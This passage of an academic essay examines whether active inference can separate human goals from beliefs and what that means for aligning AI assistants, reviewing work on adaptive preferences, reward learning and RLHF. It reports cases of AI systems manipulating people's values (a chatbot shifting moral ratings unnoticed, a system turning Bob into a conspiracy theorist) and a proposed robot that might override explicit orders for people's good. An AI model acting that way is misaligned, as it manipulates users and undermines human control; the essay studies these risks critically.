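- In "Hellenistic adaptation", which takes its name from the Stoics and Epicureans, someone gives up a desire because it has little chance of success and makes her unhappy. Getting over a former lover is an example.
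- In sour grapes, someone adopts an unsupported belief that the thing was never worth having.
- In learned helplessness, someone still has the desire but no longer acts on it, because nothing she did ever helped.

Breakey defends only the first, arguing that it makes people happier and that they can choose it for themselves. Optimistic predictive processing can distinguish the first two, since the fox has an extra false prediction about how the grapes taste. Helplessness is harder to distinguish. Someone who has given up hope of a better life and no longer wants one is content, while someone who has given up hope but still wants one is not, yet both make the same prediction and neither acts.

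How a preference began doesn't settle whether to respect it. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Bruckner (*In defense of adaptive preferences*, 2009) therefore proposes, in Breakey's summary, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it would endorse it after examining it.

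Amy passes this test, but so might a woman who has never seen any other way to live. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose work Robeyns describes, adds an outside standard. She considers a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in good ones. Khader also warns that outsiders who apply such standards may mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

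An assistant could reduce the risk of both errors by giving the woman real options and information before it tries to change what she wants. It should then help with the hopes she has once she knows the alternatives. Even this isn't a perfect test. In a British study that Robeyns reports, past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. An assistant may therefore need to let people try an option before it takes their refusal as final.

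### A belief that keeps friends

Some people hold on to a belief because giving it up would be expensive. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model this by extending active inference so that an agent has preferences about its own beliefs. The agent adopts the belief with the highest total of:

affective utility + α × accuracy − λ × cost of change

Affective utility is how good it is to hold the belief, including its social rewards. Accuracy measures how well the belief explains the evidence, and the cost of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one. If α and λ are both 1 and every belief is equally pleasant, the agent follows Bayes' rule. If the affective utility rises in proportion to the agent's confidence, up to a maximum of *u*, the best belief satisfies:

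new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(u/λ)

Suppose a man's friends all follow a diet, and he thinks there is an even chance that it works. He then reads about a trial whose results are four times as likely if it doesn't work. With α and λ at 1, Bayes' rule lowers his confidence to 0.2. But if his friends would drop him for doubting it, and *u* is 2.08, the last term multiplies his odds by 8. His odds become ¼ × 8 = 2, so his confidence ends at 0.67, higher than before he read about the trial.

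Hyland and Albarracin also simulated two agents with the same starting belief and the same evidence but opposite wishes about what to believe. The agents ended far apart when α and λ were both low. A high α brought them closer because the evidence outweighed their wishes, and a high λ did so because neither moved far from their shared starting belief. The paper contains no new data from people, so it shows only that such costs could produce polarisation.

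The model depends on separating preferences from beliefs. The man wants to believe in the diet more strongly than the evidence allows. If a theory treated this want as a firm prediction that the diet works, it could not describe the conflict between what he wants to believe and what the evidence supports.

The man should get to keep his friends, but his prediction about the diet should follow the evidence. An assistant can help with both by easing his fear that he would lose his friends if he doubted the diet. Hyland and Albarracin cite research in which American partisans greatly overestimated how badly their own side would react to dissent, and worried less after thinking about their past loyalty. If the man stopped fearing for his friendships, *u* would be zero and his confidence would fall to 0.2 without any further argument about diets.

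They also recommend giving people information in small steps that lead towards "desired beliefs", but they don't say who should desire them. Small steps reduce resistance to false beliefs as well as true ones. The assistant must therefore move people only towards what the evidence supports, and do so openly. If the man knowingly prefers keeping his friends to investigating a harmless diet, the assistant can answer honestly when he asks and otherwise leave him alone.

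### Assistants that can change what people want

Chatbots may already be able to change people's goals. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

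The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, because people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is weaker, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still like the persuader.

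Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an assistant should maximise if its actions can change the person's reward function, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracies at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at 100. Over three steps, these ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one.

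Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives manipulation the freest hand |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Prevents a change of mind, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
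| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Can't improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Favours clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
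| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Video recommenders that maximise clicks resemble the first row. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

How we judge this example depends on the story as well as the numbers. If we replace the conspiracies with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the ratings stay the same, but many parents would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective.

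Their framework also combines beliefs and preferences in the single "cognitive state" that determines a person's ratings, which can make honest information look like manipulation. The man who distrusted his tap valued drinking from it at 0 and walking to the shop at 8. If an assistant shows him that the water is safe, he will value the tap at 10. But his old ratings put the tap 8 below the walk, so ParetoUD forbids telling him. Designers can avoid this by modelling his beliefs separately.

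*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) does model them separately, and proposes five limits on an AI system's influence. The system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the outcome when they look back. It should not change their preferences too much or too fast compared with a baseline, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. It should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

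Each limit excludes some bad influence, but several have faults already shown in the table. Bob the convert would endorse his conversion in hindsight. Kanwal and Tran rely partly on the limit on change to prevent such cases, but admit that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Without intervention, Vasanti might have stayed resigned for years longer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, has a related problem. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on it and feels that the new view is authentically theirs, but a very skilful manipulator could produce that feeling too.

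### Which problems come from the reduction

Most of these difficulties don't depend on how the brain stores goals. Elster addressed his question to utilitarians, and an ordinary Humean can say that Derek would have one set of desires before becoming a poet and another afterwards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why better information doesn't remove the problem. An assistant can aim at what someone would prefer if she knew more, but those informed preferences may still change as she gets older, makes a deliberate effort, or has a transformative experience. Even if neuroscientists found separate stores for beliefs and desires, the assistant would still have to decide which of a person's preferences to serve.

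The reduction adds a problem about correcting beliefs. Kanwal and Tran's rule that an assistant shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate is sensible if goals aren't beliefs. But on the optimistic account, the thirsty woman's motive is a false prediction that her body has enough water. If an assistant corrected that prediction, she would have no motive to drink. A defender would have to exempt such predictions from correction, but couldn't exempt every firm prediction, because that would also protect Cath's expectation of rejection.

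Reducing desires to predictions makes Cath's case harder than it needs to be. A Humean can say that she wants the job and is wrong about her chances, so the assistant should show her the evidence and help her practise for the interview. This help doesn't change what she wants, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later desires. But if her prediction of rejection is also one of her goals, the same help does change what she wants, and the assistant needs a further reason to think the change is for the better.

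## Can an AI learn human goals without separating them from beliefs?

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning has to know or guess what a person believes before working out what she wants, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred reward function. Some researchers have proposed systems that would learn from people without separating their beliefs from their desires. The proposals range from small simulations to the standard way of training chatbots. Most of them still contain a separate store of preferences, either in the AI system or in the judgements that people supply to it.

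### Preferring what the expert sees next

Designers of active inference agents usually write the preferred outcomes by hand. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, had agents learn them from an expert instead. One of their tasks was the mountain-car problem, in which the car has to back away from the summit before it can climb to it. A designer who just gives high probability to positions near the summit penalises the car for this detour. Shin and colleagues' agent instead studies recordings of an expert and estimates how probable each next observation is, given the present one. It then treats those probabilities as its preferences. At each step it receives:

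reward = ln(preferred probability of the next observation) + information gained

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds the actions that earn the most reward. The agent learns for itself how its actions change what it observes.

The experts were trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection, and each learner learned its preferences from 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations. The other tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-jointed arm. Learned preferences worked better than handwritten ones on the mountain car and the pole. With handwritten preferences, the agent hardly learned the mountain car task at all. The method also beat an older form of inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks. Compared with copying the expert's actions, it did about as well on the mountain car and worse on the pole. The information term made little difference.

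Shin and colleagues say inverse reinforcement learning is no longer ill-posed under their approach. It always returns an answer, because the recordings show how often one observation follows another. But that frequency depends on both what the expert believes and what the expert wants. If a system watches the man with the bottled water for ten days and he walks to the shop on nine of them, it will learn to prefer the shop with probability 0.9, whether he distrusts his tap or dislikes the taste. The news that the water is safe won't change that preference. The system keeps its own preferences separate from its model of the world, but it doesn't separate the man's desires from his beliefs.

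How often an expert gets an outcome also depends on luck. Suppose an expert angler catches a fish on one cast in ten. Without the information term, the system scores ln 0.1 = −2.3 for a fish and ln 0.9 = −0.1 for an empty hook, so it would do best by never catching anything. With the term, it would aim for the expert's rate of one in ten and reject a bait that worked half the time. The control tasks couldn't reveal this problem, because in them the present position and the action almost entirely determine the next position.

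Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, avoid the angler's problem by having their robot learn preferences only from successful attempts. The robot gets five demonstrations and then practises. One part of its model predicts what will happen, and another predicts the states that a successful attempt would pass through. The robot estimates the reward for each prediction, then subtracts the shortfall, which they call "preference regret", from the first estimate. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, plus a small bonus for uncertainty. They report that their method outperformed other leading methods of learning from demonstrations.

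The robot has a separate preference term and also receives an ordinary reward from its surroundings, so something outside the robot has to determine which attempts count as successes. This is easy in a laboratory task, but nobody can label the man's trips to the shop as successes without first knowing what he wanted from them.

### Agreeing about the world

If goals are only predictions, designers could try to make an AI system's predictions agree with ours and let its goals follow. Roman Leventov argued for this in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023). Leventov describes an active inference agent's plans as sequences of predicted states and actions. The agent can abandon any predicted state at the next step, so Leventov considers talk of its "goals" not very important. Leventov argues that people and AI systems should agree on methods of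 reasoning, scientific theories and facts. Methods matter most, because reasoners who share them can work towards agreement on the rest. If they also start from the same facts, they should arrive at the same plans.

Leventov's example is a request to make people happy. An AI system that receives it needs a theory of happiness and a way to tell who is happy. It also needs a view on whether other animals count, and on whether it would be acceptable to merge people with machines. A system that differed from us on any of these could do what we asked and produce something we would hate. This is a good argument that designers can't give an AI system a goal without the concepts the goal depends on. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* adds the worry that a person's values may have no definite meaning in situations that her model of the world doesn't cover.

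However, shared beliefs are not enough to prevent conflict. A reader replied to Leventov by imagining an agent and its exact copy in a place with resources for only one of them. They share every method, theory and fact, but they still have to compete. Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat". Both agents predict "I will have enough", but each prediction is about the agent making it. A designer could end the competition by making both predict that the original will have enough, but the designer would then be deciding whose needs come first, which the agents' agreement about the facts doesn't settle.

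Leventov includes ethics among the methods of reasoning, so a defender could argue that agents with the same methods would also agree about who should get the resources. But agreeing on methods would then include agreeing on values, so the problem of goals would remain as part of the problem of agreeing on methods. The proposal is also untested. Leventov thinks we would first need a theory of intelligent agents in which accounts of knowledge, rationality and ethics fit together.

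### Acting as people are expected to act

Ratoff hopes that a predictive architecture could itself make AI systems safer. In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (Ratoff, 2021), he argues that future AI systems with general intelligence will use predictive processing, perhaps because it is the easiest design to build or the only one that works. He also argues that these systems will come to value humanity and avoid harming people, whatever motives they start with.

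The appeal of this idea is clearest for an agent that learns to predict how people behave and then acts as it predicts. Suppose that in the agent's records, half of the people who could help a stranger did so, and one person in a million tried to seize power. Helping then has a surprise of 0.7 nats and trying to seize power has a surprise of 13.8 nats, so an agent that minimises surprise will not try to seize power.

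The same arithmetic counts against anything that people rarely do, including curing a disease that no doctor has been able to cure. An agent that did only typical human things could still be useful, for example by doing an ordinary accountant's work in a second. But developers who want more have to give the agent a different target, such as a world without the disease. Predictive processing allows this because it describes how an agent reduces an error but doesn't specify what the agent must compare. If the error is the gap between the present state of the world and a state that the developers have chosen, the agent will work towards that state whether it is good or bad.

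Nearly everyone in the records of human conduct had ordinary human powers, so the records also provide little evidence about how people would behave with much greater ones. An agent with such powers would have to extrapolate from the records.

Jan Kulveit's account of human motivation suggests that an agent's starting motives matter. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says that without "fixed priors", such as an expected body temperature, an active inference system would basically try to make its environment more predictable. Someone who has learned to expect a sweater on cold days will pick one up on the way out, and so stay close to their expected body temperature.

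An AI system that learned only from records of what people do could learn to predict that they put on sweaters when they are cold, without having a body temperature of its own to maintain. Because it would learn the habit without sharing the reason for it, it could act differently from a person in an unfamiliar situation. To make the system share that reason, designers would have to choose fixed priors for it, which would function as separate preferences.

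### Robots that infer what others expect

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Friston, offer a more detailed plan in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024). They want an AI system to infer other agents' models of the world from what those agents see and do. In active inference, they say, "expectations are preferences", so a system that has learned someone's model also knows what she wants. The inference is much easier if the system assumes that she is like itself, but an AI teacher, for example, can't assume that about a pupil.

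They measure a person's well-being by how well her model predicts what happens to her:

well-being = ln(probability that her model gives to her data) = −harm

Suppose Cath's model gives a rejection letter a probability of 0.95 and a job offer 0.05. By this measure, the letter harms her by 0.05 nats and the offer by 3.0, so a robot that used the measure would try to protect her from the offer. If Da Costa and colleagues appealed to her deeper expectation of being valued, the robot would need a way to rank her expectations, which the single measure doesn't provide.

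The robot also needs preferences of its own. Da Costa and colleagues point out that understanding other people doesn't make an agent kind, since a competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate them. They illustrate a benevolent design with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. The robot's preferred distribution over harm to a person puts most of the probability on low values, and the robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. The design therefore keeps its forecast of harm separate from its target level of harm.

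Trying to match this target could make the robot dangerous. Suppose its preferred distribution gives "some harm" a probability of 0.1. Between two equally ambiguous plans, it will choose one that harms the person one time in ten over one that never does, just as the hungry animal turned down guaranteed food. Even at 0.001, it would choose harming the person one time in a thousand over never harming them. A designer could avoid this by turning the target into an ordinary utility function for the robot to maximise.

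Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn obedience, because disobedience surprises people and surprise counts as harm. But they admit it might override explicit orders if it judged that doing so would make people better off, and they suggest limiting its abilities until it understands people well enough. The plan is conceptual, and they say no one has yet developed agents that can represent other agents with different models.

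Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, deliberately keeps beliefs and preferences separate. The design uses sentences instead of tables of numbers to describe what states look like, what actions do and which outcomes the agent prefers, so people could read and change the preferences. Its many agents form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences down to the next.

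Wen reports no experiments, but proposes testing the design on a set of visual reasoning puzzles and measuring how well the agents respond to correction. A language model would have to interpret the sentences. A readable preference gives people control only if it determines what the system does. Wen warns that other systems trained to follow written principles may produce "safe-sounding" answers that have little to do with their behaviour, and agents built to this design could do the same.

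By 2026 Friston had co-written a paper that treats the separation of belief and desire as part of active inference. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, say that the framework "explicitly preserves this classical structure". They want to study AI systems with a technique from psychiatry, in which researchers fit an active inference model to a patient's choices and see which parameters explain the symptoms. They also argue that external constraints will become less effective as AI systems become more capable agents, so people will have to control them by adjusting the systems' preferences.

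This kind of control requires changing an agent's preferences without also changing its beliefs. That is easy in a model with a separate table for preferences, but it may not be possible in a system that merely behaves as though it had one. The fitted preferences will also be wrong if the researchers are wrong about what the system believes, as happened with Ann.

Some alignment researchers hope to combine active inference with expected utility by treating an agent as a coalition of parts, each with its own expectations and goals. The parts could use a betting market to settle disagreements about forecasts, since events eventually show which forecast was right. They would need something like a vote to settle disagreements about values, which events can't resolve. Beliefs and goals could share concepts in such an agent, so a change in a concept would affect both. But the agent would still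 need one procedure for deciding what is true and another for deciding what to pursue. The proposal is still a sketch and lacks a full mathematical theory.

### Turning a reward into probabilities

Language models are the most widely used systems that combine prediction with human preferences. A model first learns to predict text, which gives it a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. Developers then collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and tune the language model to earn a high reward. If they used the reward alone, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which they call the reference:

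score = expected reward − β × (divergence of the tuned model from the reference)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure. At the highest score, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any improvement. This means that reward − β × ln(tuned/reference) has to be the same for every answer, which gives:

tuned probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

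Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the result of updating on it. They connect this to active inference, which also describes an agent by a probability distribution over what it should do. On their interpretation, tuning absorbs the reward into the model's probabilities, so the tuned model no longer has a separate reward.

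The reward is recoverable if we still have the reference:

reward = β × ln(tuned/reference) + a constant for that prompt

Suppose tuning with β = 0.1 raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The implied reward is 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11, plus an unknown constant. The constant is unknown because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the tuned model. If there is only one other answer, its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so its reward is 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07, plus the same constant. The two rewards therefore differ by about 0.18, whatever the constant is.

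The tuned model alone doesn't determine even this difference. In the table, answer A always ends up with a probability of 0.6 and answer B with 0.4:

| Reference probability of A | Implied reward of A | Implied reward of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.14 | −0.18 |

Someone who saw only the tuned model couldn't tell whether the reward favoured A, B or neither. They would have to compare two distributions to find out.

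### What the comparison measures

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, which doesn't need a separate reward model. In the usual model of human judgements, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0.18 in A's favour, for example, means that people choose A about 54 per cent of the time. Because the unknown constant cancels when the rewards are subtracted, developers can replace each reward with β × ln(tuned/reference) and adjust the language model directly until it fits the judgements. The method still needs the reference for comparison.

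*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) calculates the same reward word by word. If tuning doubles the probability of an answer's first word, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third by half, the whole answer becomes three times as probable and its reward is again 0.11. The paper uses this calculation instead of a trained reward model, with no further human judgements. An explicit reward model, which stores preferences separately, can still be worth keeping even when the mathematics doesn't require one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that developers can use such models to filter out poor answers and improve prompts.

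The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither is a tuned version of the other. Christian and colleagues applied it to Llama and Gemma, two families of openly released models. A word that both models would almost never say can still have a large log ratio. If its probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, compared with 1.1 for an answer whose probability triples. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared.

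The implied reward describes a difference between two models, and it is evidence about someone's goals only if that person's judgements caused the difference. Llama's developers didn't create Llama by rewarding Gemma for saying "Freedom", so an implied reward for that word doesn't show that they valued it.

Christian and colleagues also found the same bias in ten leading reward models, which developers build by training a language model on human judgements. Those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. So even if a system has a separate component for preferences, that component can still partly reflect what its predictor absorbed from text.

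*LC-ERD* (2026) reads a reward from the scores inside a single language model, but it still relies on a second distribution. It assumes maximum entropy, under which an agent with no rewards would choose every option equally often, so its reference is a uniform distribution. For the two answers in the table, the reference would be 0.5 each and the rewards would differ by 0.04 in favour of A, whatever the model had been like before tuning. *LC-ERD* also adds a rule, choosing the smallest reward that fits, to make the result unique. A model trained on ordinary text gives high probability to statements that people make because they believe them, so this method would count "the tap water is unsafe" as something the people who wrote it wanted to be true.

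To use the formula on the man who walks to the shop, an observer would need to know how often he would go there if he had the same beliefs but no preferences. No record of his behaviour contains this reference distribution, and an observer who assumed that he would choose at random would only be guessing at it.

The judgements used for tuning also mix beliefs with desires. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that recommends bottled water to one that recommends tap water. She may think tap water is dangerous or dislike its taste, and the reward model records the same preference in both cases. Korbak and colleagues note that raters in two studies agreed only 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement may be about facts and some about taste, but the reward formula doesn't distinguish them. Developers could show the rater good evidence that the water is safe and ask her again. If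 she changed her mind, her first rating would have reflected a belief that a helpful assistant should have corrected.
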